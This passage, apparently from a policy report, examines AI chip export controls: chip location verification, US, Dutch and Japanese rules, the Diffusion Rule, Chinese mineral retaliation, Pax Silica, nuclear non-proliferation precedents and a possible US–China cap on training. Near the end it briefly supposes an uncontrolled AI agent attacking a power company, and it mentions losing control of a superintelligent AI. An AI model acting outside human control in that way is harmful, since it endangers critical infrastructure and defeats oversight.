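Location verification would reduce the need for such visits. A computer at a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, then measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. If the computer is in Singapore, for example, the chip can't be in China.

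A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network could cause the delay. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but can only raise suspicion that it is somewhere else. Timing replies to several computers in different places would narrow down the location. Engineers would also have to protect the secret key in each chip, since anyone who copied it could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

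The Chip Security Act, which US senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could do this. A voluntary tool mainly helps honest owners find stolen chips, because smugglers wouldn't turn it on. A compulsory one would also need to work on chips already in use, or smugglers would prefer the older models.

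Transit states have less to do under this approach than under inspections, since the chip can report to its manufacturer without a customs officer's help. But if a chip stops reporting, someone still has to find out why. The manufacturer could refuse repairs, software updates and further sales to the registered owner, which would matter to a real data-centre company but hardly at all to a shell company. Recovering the chip or arresting the broker would again be up to the local police.

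Buyers also fear that a chip able to report its location might let Washington spy on it or switch it off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it was selling legally in China. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The same worry could lead neutral governments to buy chips without tracking, even slightly worse ones, so tracking is most useful while the tracked chips have no good substitute.

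Regulators can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. Lind and Mastanduno quote an analyst who said in 2023 that a Chinese company could legally rent banned Nvidia chips from any cloud provider. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, and in January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Providers are better placed than customs officers to enforce these controls because they can watch an account continuously and close it at once. But a provider in Malaysia that rents its computers to a Chinese developer can comply with Malaysia's permit rule and pass every location check while the developer trains a model on them.

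## How have governments coordinated AI export controls so far?

In October 2022, the United States wrote its own controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, outside the supplier regimes. It then persuaded, exempted or threatened the governments whose companies could undercut those controls. The Netherlands and Japan followed within a year. Coordination beyond these three countries has been much looser, and since 2025 the United States has made some of the largest exceptions itself.

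### The October 2022 rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export AI chips above a set performance level, including Nvidia's best, to China. The same rules restricted equipment sales to Chinese factories making advanced chips, including processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or smaller. American citizens and residents needed a licence to help those factories, and American engineers left some Chinese plants within days. Lind and Mastanduno write that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the approach as a "high fence around a small yard". He meant a tight ban on a few technologies with military uses and open trade in the rest.

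The United States could not keep chipmaking tools from China on its own. American companies lead in machines for etching, deposition and inspection, but Tokyo Electron in Japan makes competing etching and deposition tools. Only ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan make the immersion lithography machines that Chinese factories needed. In the supplier model, a lone supplier that refuses a sale loses revenue and gains little security. Applied Materials told investors to expect about $2.5 billion in lost sales over the next year, and Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The United States imposed its controls anyway, expecting its allies to follow.

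### The Netherlands and Japan follow

Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023 but published no text. Japan put controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment into effect on 23 July. Dutch controls on ASML's newer immersion machines followed on 1 September. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules.

The Dutch controls at first left out two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, which can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over sales of both models to advanced Chinese factories because the machines contained some American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained jurisdiction by adopting the American limit and requiring its own licences for the two models. ASML then applied to the Dutch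 government instead of the American one, with much the same result for the Chinese customer.

Washington made the same offer more openly in December 2024. Its new rules on foreign-made equipment exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls, but applied to equipment from South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia. This gave allies a reason to cooperate that had little to do with fear of China.

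### Buying in the gap

The Japanese rules took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch rules 329 days after. ASML could keep shipping under its existing licences until the end of 2023, nearly 15 months after the United States acted.

Meanwhile, according to Chinese customs figures, China's imports of chipmaking machines rose 14% in 2023 to almost $40 billion, although its total imports fell by about 5%. In December, the last month before the Dutch licences ran out, China imported $1.1 billion worth of lithography machines from the Netherlands, almost 1,000% more than a year earlier. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

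Stockpiling explains only part of this. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders that it had been too busy to meet, and many of the machines were older types that no rule covered. China's share also stayed high after the deadline, at 49% in early 2024. At about the same time, China accounted for more than 40% of sales at Applied Materials and Lam, which had been under controls from the start. Chinese firms were evidently also buying equipment for ordinary chips from any supplier allowed to sell it.

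Still, a lithography machine can run for decades, so one delivered during the gap adds capacity long after it has closed. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, a Washington group that favours stricter controls, puts the number of Dutch immersion machines China has imported in the hundreds. The United States was probably right to act early rather than wait for its allies, since waiting would have let Chinese firms stock up on American machines as well. Ideally, all three governments would have started on the same day, but they would have had to negotiate without warning the buyers.

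### Waivers for Korean and Taiwanese factories

The October 2022 rules also threatened factories in China that belonged to allies' companies. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix each depended on such factories. Samsung made around 40% of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix made a similar share of its DRAM, the main working memory of computers, in Wuxi. Taiwan's TSMC had a plant in Nanjing. Without American equipment and spare parts, these factories would have declined, hurting companies whose support Washington needed.

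Within days the United States gave all three companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it let the two Korean firms import equipment indefinitely as "validated end users", approved buyers who don't need a licence for each shipment. TSMC received the same status in 2024.

The waivers got South Korea and Taiwan to accept the controls, but they also let controlled machines keep entering China and Chinese staff keep learning to run them. The exempted companies kept assets worth billions of dollars in China, which left them open to pressure from Beijing. A government whose main companies hold exemptions also has less reason to adopt matching controls of its own.

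In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the status from all three at the end of the year. Officials said they would license equipment to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them. The companies then got annual licences for 2026. Annual licences make expansion easier to prevent and give Washington something to bargain with every year, but they leave the companies unsure whether they can rely on American promises.

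### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, its most ambitious attempt to manage many states at once. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers.

The first tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies could buy AI chips almost freely. The third was China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could buy none. Around 150 countries were in the second tier. According to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, buyers there could import up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without a licence. Larger orders counted towards a national limit of 50,000, which rose to 100,000 if the country's government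 reached a formal agreement with the United States. A company that met strict security requirements could import up to 320,000 chips.

The rule restricted access to chips, but a middle-tier government could get more of them by cooperating with American controls, much as neutral suppliers kept their access to Western technology by cooperating with CoCom. But Washington had set the tiers itself, and it placed members of the same alliances in different tiers. Ten members of the European Union were in the first tier and 17, including Poland, were in the second, although most goods move freely between them. Israel, Singapore and India were also in the second tier.

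The rule also included the first American export control on model weights. It required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and exempted open-weight models.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). The Bureau argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". President Trump was in the Gulf that week announcing large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both second-tier countries under the rule. While lifting the limit on what other countries could buy from Nvidia, the Bureau also warned companies that using advanced Chinese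 chips, including Huawei's Ascend, could violate American law.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possible replacements, including a worldwide system without tiers, tighter controls on smuggling hotspots, and separate deals with individual governments. The administration has mostly moved towards the last two, through the Gulf agreements and its licence requirement for five transit states. It also considered a broader draft rule, which 3DTested reports would have required prior approval for purchases of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai objected that buyers would have to give Washington sensitive commercial information without similar openness in return. Holland & Knight (2026) found that no replacement had appeared by June 2026.

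### China retaliates with minerals

CoCom's members seldom had to fear that the Soviet Union would cut off something they needed. By contrast, China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium. Rare earths are used in the strong magnets in cars, weapons and wind turbines, and some specialised chips contain gallium.

China announced export licensing for the chip materials gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their equipment rules. On 3 December 2024, a day after a new set of American chip controls, it banned exports of both to the United States and forbade companies in other countries to pass them on. In April 2025, this time in response to American tariffs, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The requirement applied to every destination, so buyers in Europe and Japan also ran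 short, and some carmakers stopped production lines.

That October China went further, claiming authority over foreign-made goods that contained as little as 0.1% by value of certain Chinese rare earths. The rule closely imitated American extraterritorial controls. The United States had just extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Both sides suspended these measures for a year after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 30 October.

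On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes basic chips, because it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. Within days, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Carmakers began to run out of parts, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control.

In the supplier model, retaliation raises the security benefit that each supplier needs to keep refusing sales. Suppose three suppliers share a market worth *M* a year and value next year's earnings at 90% of this year's. Without retaliation, each needs a security benefit of at least 0.4*M* a year. If the buyer can inflict losses of 0.2*M* a year on each supplier that refuses, the threshold rises to 0.6*M*. The losses have no natural ceiling, since a shortage of cheap magnets can halt factories unrelated to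 chips. A buyer that wants to break up a coalition can also concentrate retaliation on the least committed member.

### Nvidia's H20 becomes a bargaining chip

Nvidia designed the H20 in 2023 to fall just below the American limits so that it could keep selling in China. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the chip, which stopped sales and forced Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion. In July the administration promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to the supply of Chinese magnets, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 a negotiating chip. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the American government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

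Few sales of the H20 followed, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. In December 2025 Trump still said that he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance by the measure American rules use, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the Bureau carried this out in January 2026 by combining an easier licence policy with a 25% tariff on the chips when they pass through the United States. Officials had presumed since 2022 that they would refuse such sales, but they now judge each application separately if the chip is already on the American market, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

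The reversal undermined the argument that had persuaded allies to act. Washington had asked the Dutch and the Japanese to give up sales for the sake of security, and was now trading security controls for magnets and a share of the revenue. An ally could reasonably conclude that if it refused a sale, Washington might later allow that sale as a concession to Beijing. In defence of the American position, selling chips may keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, while selling lithography machines would help them replace it. Even so, the policy lets American companies make the permitted sales and leaves foreign toolmakers to bear most of the remaining losses.

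Despite their irritation with the United States, the Netherlands and Japan kept their controls, and the European Union added chipmaking equipment to its common list in November 2025. Having their own controls protects these allies from American extraterritorial rules, and they also have security reasons for keeping them. But they have been much less willing to accept new American demands.

### The rules at the end of 2026

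| Item | American position | Position of partners |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips up to roughly the H200's level, sold to China | Case-by-case review since January 2026 | The EU licenses some advanced chips under its own list |
| More powerful AI chips, sold to China | Presumption of denial | As above |
| AI chips for Chinese companies operating abroad | Licence required | Malaysia requires a permit to send American AI chips onward |
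| Chipmaking equipment | Broad controls, last tightened in December 2024; no servicing of advanced Chinese factories | The Netherlands and Japan license sales but allow servicing |
| Weights of closed models | Rule of January 2025, unenforced since that May | No common control |

The guidance in the third row, issued on 31 May 2026, settled a question left open when the Diffusion Rule ended. The Bureau confirmed that a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. A Chinese company's data centre in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese when the company buys the chips, though not necessarily when it rents them.

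Governments do not coordinate controls on model weights, but access to models has still become a diplomatic issue. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists the revocation of access to Fable, an Anthropic model, among recent American moves that allies tolerated.

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would write the existing American equipment controls into law, so no president could drop them alone, and would impose them on allies that missed its deadline for matching them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026, and it had co-sponsors from both parties, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The committee's text gives agencies 90 days to identify the most important equipment and factories, and requires them to repeat the review every year for five years (House Foreign Affairs Committee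 (2026)). According to ChinaTalk, the Senate version is much the same in substance but leans more toward offering allies positive incentives.

The important change concerns the servicing of chipmaking machines. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this maintenance. ChinaTalk doubts this, because the companies mostly hire their field engineers in China, and a Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might supply replacement lasers. Lithography machines would be the hardest to keep running.

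ChinaTalk also argues that allies would object less to the bill than they did to the 1982 pipeline sanctions, since Washington has negotiated for years and only company profits are at stake. The Dutch prime minister's public opposition suggests this is optimistic. The bill may not pass this year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's main alternative to compulsion is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to coordinate the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. It began in Washington in December 2025. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* lists seven signatories: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. It says the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, but Elcano Royal Institute's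 *Pax Silica* counts both among the founders. Taiwan, the EU and Canada had guest status.

By its second summit, in June 2026, the group had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). The European Commission signed for the EU during the summit (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and 35 economies signed a looser statement on AI opportunity. The United States then drafted a letter warning those 35 against joining China's rival framework (Stanciuc, *Pax Silica*, 2026).

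Bean supports the initiative but concedes that it has few tangible results. Those he finds include a training programme with Stanford University and a pilot project to verify cargo in Panama. He also reports criticism that the initiative is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The next step was the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, signed on 15 November 2026 by the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the fullest account.

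The signatories agreed to define "sensitive technologies" as goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that are essential to the AI supply chain and could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage if stolen or transferred to them. They defined "critical infrastructure" as ports, energy, communications and the digital systems that the supply chain depends on. They also affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all".

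They also proposed five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the adoption of AI in major industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own policies on sensitive technology. It imposes no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and any specific measures will depend on later decisions.

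The definitions are also far broader than those in an export-control list. A Wassenaar entry gives a measurable threshold, so a customs officer in any member state can check a machine against it. "Manufacturing capabilities essential to AI" could include almost any chip factory tool, so two governments could accept the phrase and still license quite different things. A general promise of vigilance also does not stop one signatory from approving a sale that another has refused.

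Five of the ten signatories, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had been in the second tier of the Diffusion Rule, so Washington is now seeking partnerships with some governments whose chip purchases it had planned to cap. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign, although any control depends on the chipmaking machines made in the Netherlands and the chips made in Taiwan.

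Money may matter more than the text in keeping the group together. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but found no record of how much Congress had approved or officials had spent. The Panama project, worth up to $50 million, would combine shipping records and customs declarations to identify risky cargo. That could help against chip smuggling if transit states join and act on the warnings.

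Chinese criticism came quickly. The foreign ministry repeated that AI is a common asset of humanity and that governments should not form exclusive blocs around it. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) argues that excluding China would raise costs and deprive other countries' companies of a large market. The state-run paper also cites an Associated Press report that American controls had sped up the growth of Chinese chipmakers and weakened Nvidia's position in China. The warning about lost markets is accurate and probably the most persuasive argument for the smaller signatories. But China's own controls on rare earths cut off companies in countries that had done nothing to provoke them, which makes its defence of open supply chains less convincing.

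### Who has undercut whom?

The clearest case of possible backfilling involves Japanese tools. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials, so it can take their place when export controls bar them from selling or servicing an etching machine in China. China accounted for 47% of Tokyo Electron's sales in early 2024, but much of that was equipment for ordinary chips, which American firms could also sell, so the figure doesn't measure how much business moved from them to Tokyo Electron. ASML's servicing keeps Chinese factories running but takes no orders from American rivals, because no American company makes lithography machines.

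China itself created another opening for rival suppliers in May 2023, when it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. According to press reports, American officials had already asked South Korea to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from filling any gap left by such a ban. The South Korean government left the decision to the companies.

Governments have commonly delayed agreement to get better terms, and this has often worked. South Korea's companies got waivers, and the Dutch kept two machine models outside their first set of rules for a year. Washington is now trying to end such delays with the MATCH Act's deadline.

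Free-riding is harder to identify, because a government that keeps selling may disagree about the danger. ChinaTalk reports American complaints that servicing in China brings allied toolmakers as much as 25% of their income while American firms have to stay out. This looks like free-riding if the Dutch and Japanese governments believe slowing China's chip industry makes them safer. Their own controls suggest they do, to some extent, but perhaps not enough to give up as much as a quarter of a major company's income.

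### Harder conditions than CoCom's

Lind and Mastanduno argue that today's coalition has a harder job than CoCom had. The United States has more at stake in its rivalry with China than its partners do, while European and East Asian economies have more to lose from restricting trade. South Korea sends about a fifth of its exports to China, and Japan slightly less, much larger shares than CoCom's members sent to the Soviet bloc. The Dutch government does not have to plan for a Chinese invasion, as it once did for a Soviet one. Japan has more reason to worry about China, which may help explain why its rules took effect before the Dutch ones.

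China is also a more capable target than the Soviet Union was. Lind and Mastanduno point out that Chinese companies, unlike Soviet factories, absorb foreign technology well and build on it. Huawei recovered from the American controls, partly by developing its own operating system. A smuggled machine or a late Dutch rule is therefore likely to harm the coalition more than a similar failure harmed CoCom.

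The coalition has one large advantage in lithography, where China depends on a single supplier for the most advanced machines. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could often choose among several Western firms. According to ChinaTalk, the advantage is weaker in etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are much closer to replacing foreign equipment.

Lind and Mastanduno think that agreement among allies will last only if Washington keeps the controls selective and avoids punishing partners for disappointing enforcement. The allies still disagree about servicing. The Dutch and Japanese governments have accepted restrictions on selling advanced machines to China, but they still let their companies maintain the ones it already has.

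## Would an agreement between the United States and China be enough?

Washington has had to bargain with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and others because it wants to keep technology from China. If the United States and China instead agreed to limit what they both build, they would need much less from other countries, at least at first. Such a limit could probably halt most progress at the frontier for a year, but over five years its success would depend more and more on states that had not signed the agreement.

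### The case for a deal between two

No other country is close to the United States and China in AI. American companies own all the leading closed models, and the open-weight models that trail them by only a few months are Chinese or American. The two countries host about 82% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022. Two governments can reach an agreement faster than forty could, and Washington and Beijing already spend heavily on monitoring each other.

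Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that the United States and China might want a deal because losing control of an AI far more intelligent than people would hurt the winner of a race as much as the loser. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so American restraint might prevent a race, not just slow one.

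Their analysis concerns who could win. A third state with no chance of winning can still matter just by hosting a data centre or publishing a model.

### How two rivals kept others from the bomb

The best historical precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the 1960s despite their Cold War rivalry. Some scholars used to explain the treaty as a grand bargain, in which most states willingly agreed not to build nuclear weapons because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. Others saw it as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the treaty needed both willing members and superpower pressure.

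The argument is that a state that prefers restraint will give up the bomb only if it expects its neighbours to do the same. A few governments want the bomb whatever others do. If they get it, the willing states may change their minds, so someone has to coerce those few governments.

Coercion is burdensome, and the target is often an ally. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would do it alone, partly because of the burden and partly because the other could exploit it. If Washington forced West Germany and Taiwan to stay non-nuclear while Moscow let its allies build nuclear weapons, Washington would weaken its own side. Each superpower therefore had to restrain its allies on the understanding that the other was doing the same.

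A hypothetical example shows why the willing states matter too. Suppose coercing one state takes 1 unit of effort, and stopping the spread completely is worth 8 units to each superpower. With 12 determined states, one superpower acting alone would need to spend 12 units, so it wouldn't act. Two sharing the work would spend 6 each, and both would benefit. With 20 determined states, each would have to spend 10, so even collusion would fail.

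Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to their experience with France and China, whose bombs made them harder to manage as allies. France tested a weapon in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China tested one in 1964.

Their evidence is records of how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and a data set of the superpowers' reactions to states that failed to join or comply. The data support the theory, and they conclude that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. One well-known case fits the theory especially closely. In August 1977 Moscow told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and no test took place there. The superpowers had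 also cooperated earlier, when they helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### Doubts about the nuclear precedent

Historians disagree about why the superpowers colluded. In *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews edited by Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse, Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China was the main cause. He points out that by the early 1960s Soviet missiles could reach the United States, so both sides needed to stabilise Europe, and that Moscow worried most about West Germany. The dates give him some support, because China had quarrelled with Moscow before it had a bomb. The bomb can't have started the quarrel, though it probably made it more serious.

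The disagreement matters for AI because the two accounts imply different triggers for cooperation. If Nuti is right, Washington and Beijing might cooperate once each believes the other's AI could do it grave harm. If Coe and Vaynman are right, they may first need a bad experience with a third state's AI, which neither has had so far.

Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, finds the theory convincing for a world with two superpowers but asks whether China would share the Soviet interest in enforcement. China has supplied reactors to Pakistan, which suggests that it would make exceptions for close partners. The United States also made an exception for Pakistan. Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

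Others give most of the credit to American power. Bell et al. (2023) emphasise the country's military, economic and nuclear-industry strength, along with a domestic consensus that made its promises credible for decades. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the American delegation got the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended indefinitely in 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, which the two superpowers together had failed to achieve in the 1960s. On this account, one dominant state can do more than two colluding ones, so coordination would be harder in a world with two leaders. The United States also lacks a comparable consensus on AI, and its rule dividing the world into three tiers of chip buyers lasted only four months.

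Collusion can also fade. Gibbons (2021) reports that in 2012 Russia strongly questioned an effort it had earlier supported to streamline nuclear inspections, even though the new process would not have applied to Russia. She suggests hostility to the United States may have been the reason.

The NPT differs from a US–China limit on AI mainly in who gives something up. The treaty let the superpowers keep their arsenals while other states abstained, so both superpowers gained from enforcing it. Under a US–China limit on AI, the two leaders would hold back while every other state could carry on and still benefit from the added safety. The leaders would then have to coerce the others or persuade them to join.

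### What the others could do

Countries other than the United States and China host about 18% of AI computing capacity, almost twice as much as China. Much of that capacity probably belongs to American cloud companies, which the US government could order to comply. It would have a harder time controlling data centres owned by Gulf or Asian governments, though most of these rely on American chips for now.

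Firms could also move their work to other countries. An American company that cannot run a large training job in Texas might run it in Abu Dhabi, and a Chinese company might rent computers in Malaysia. The agreement would have to bind companies wherever they operate, as American rules on chip purchases already do for Chinese firms. Researchers and investors can relocate even more easily than data centres can.

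The United States and China would also each be tempted to help their allies. If the United States suspected China of sharing its methods with a partner that had not signed, it might quietly do the same for Britain or Israel. The NPT's negotiators saw this danger and prohibited nuclear states from giving weapons to anyone or helping others make them. An AI agreement would need a similar promise, but model weights and training methods are far easier to transfer secretly than warheads.

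A limit also changes the incentives of states that are behind. Suppose a third country is two years behind the leaders and develops at their pace. Without a limit, it stays two years behind, but if the leaders stop, it catches up in two years and can then continue alone. A government that had thought the race hopeless might decide to invest. Lower demand for chips in the two largest markets could also make chips cheaper for other countries.

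An agreement can survive even if some capable states stay out. The NPT did, although France and China, both with nuclear weapons, didn't join until 1992. But France's nuclear weapons didn't arm other countries, whereas a French open-weight model with dangerous capabilities would be available to anyone.

### One year and five years

The table assumes that both governments cap training runs, ban the release of weights above an agreed level of danger, and comply with the agreement, and that no other state joins. The entries are judgements, and those in the five-year column are much less certain.

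| Layer | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Hardly any new suppliers | Dutch and Japanese firms could have equipped factories in several outside states |
| AI chips | Washington can still refuse most sales to outsiders | Outsiders may have other sources of usable chips |
| Data centres abroad | Covered only if the limit follows American and Chinese companies overseas | Several outside states could host large training runs |
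| Frontier models | Almost all development above the cap stops | Outsiders could reach the cap and pass it |
| New open-weight models | The strongest stop appearing | Outsiders could release models stronger than today's |
| Models already public | No effect | No effect |

The one-year column is favourable because only a few companies can build frontier models, and nearly all of them answer to the US or Chinese government. The column excludes models already in circulation. Anyone who has downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, would keep it.

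Over five years, better algorithms would undermine a cap based on computing power. By a common estimate, they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> after five years, or 243 times fewer. Switzerland's public project used roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its largest model, assuming the usual six operations per parameter for each token of training text (70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens). In five years, a small state could therefore train a model as capable as those that very large runs produce now.

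This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Much of the progress in algorithms comes from laboratories the agreement would slow down, and the best models also depend on private data and expensive training after the main run. If the computation needed fell by a factor of two each year instead of three, the same ability would take about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, five times the Swiss run. A dozen or more governments could still manage that, so the leaders would have to lower the cap regularly or bring others in before the five years were up.

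### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and made some progress on AI each time, though none of it limits what either country can train.

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years. The two governments began building institutions to address their shared vulnerabilities, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They also set up a trade board, but according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, it appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out advanced chips, AI and export controls.

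On 24 September, at the White House, Trump and Xi went further and agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that competition over technology remained unresolved.

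An incident channel between the two governments could help a lot. If an AI agent that nobody controls attacked a Chinese power company from an American data centre, Chinese officials would want to know quickly whether the US government had ordered it. But the governments would use the channel after something had gone wrong, and they could do so without restricting anything.

The third meeting was on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also describes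 an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, without specifying them.

Bessent's other remarks show how far this is from mutual restraint. He called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He also said that Nvidia's H200 would remain the most advanced AI chip China could buy. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Washington can restrict China's access to chips while discussing mutual restraint, but each new restriction gives Beijing more reason to suspect that an American proposal for a cap is meant to preserve an American lead.

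The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What APEC produced

APEC could help widen a bilateral deal because its members include Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Malaysia, which make the chips, supply the machines or sit on the smuggling routes. But the technology statement its leaders adopted in Shenzhen, covered in Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026), sets no limits on dangerous capabilities. In the full text, which Xinhua published in Chinese, the leaders welcome digital tools for small businesses, promise training for workers and acknowledge an APEC AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. They assign the follow-up work to APEC's group on human resources.

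Leaders of 21 economies can easily agree that AI should create jobs. The United States, Russia and China also issued a joint statement after their presidents met. In *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, Zhu (2026) finds that the statement contains only general principles and no specific measures to reduce nuclear risks. Zhu thinks the summit was more ceremonial than substantive.

### China's organisation and the American letter

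China is also building its own framework for AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi launched it a year later. China presents it mainly as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries, many of which the American chip controls had treated as second-tier customers.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, in June 2026 and then joined China's framework. It is the only country known to have joined both. The United States did not welcome this, because Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that advanced chips need and China has already used its own minerals as leverage in trade disputes.

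That August the State Department drafted its letter to the 35 states that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, quotes its central line from a Reuters report: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The drafters described Pax Silica as a commitment and urged governments to choose deliberately, but did not name China. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether officials would change it before then. Stanciuc's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026) reports that an American official told Reuters a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative for a competing one.

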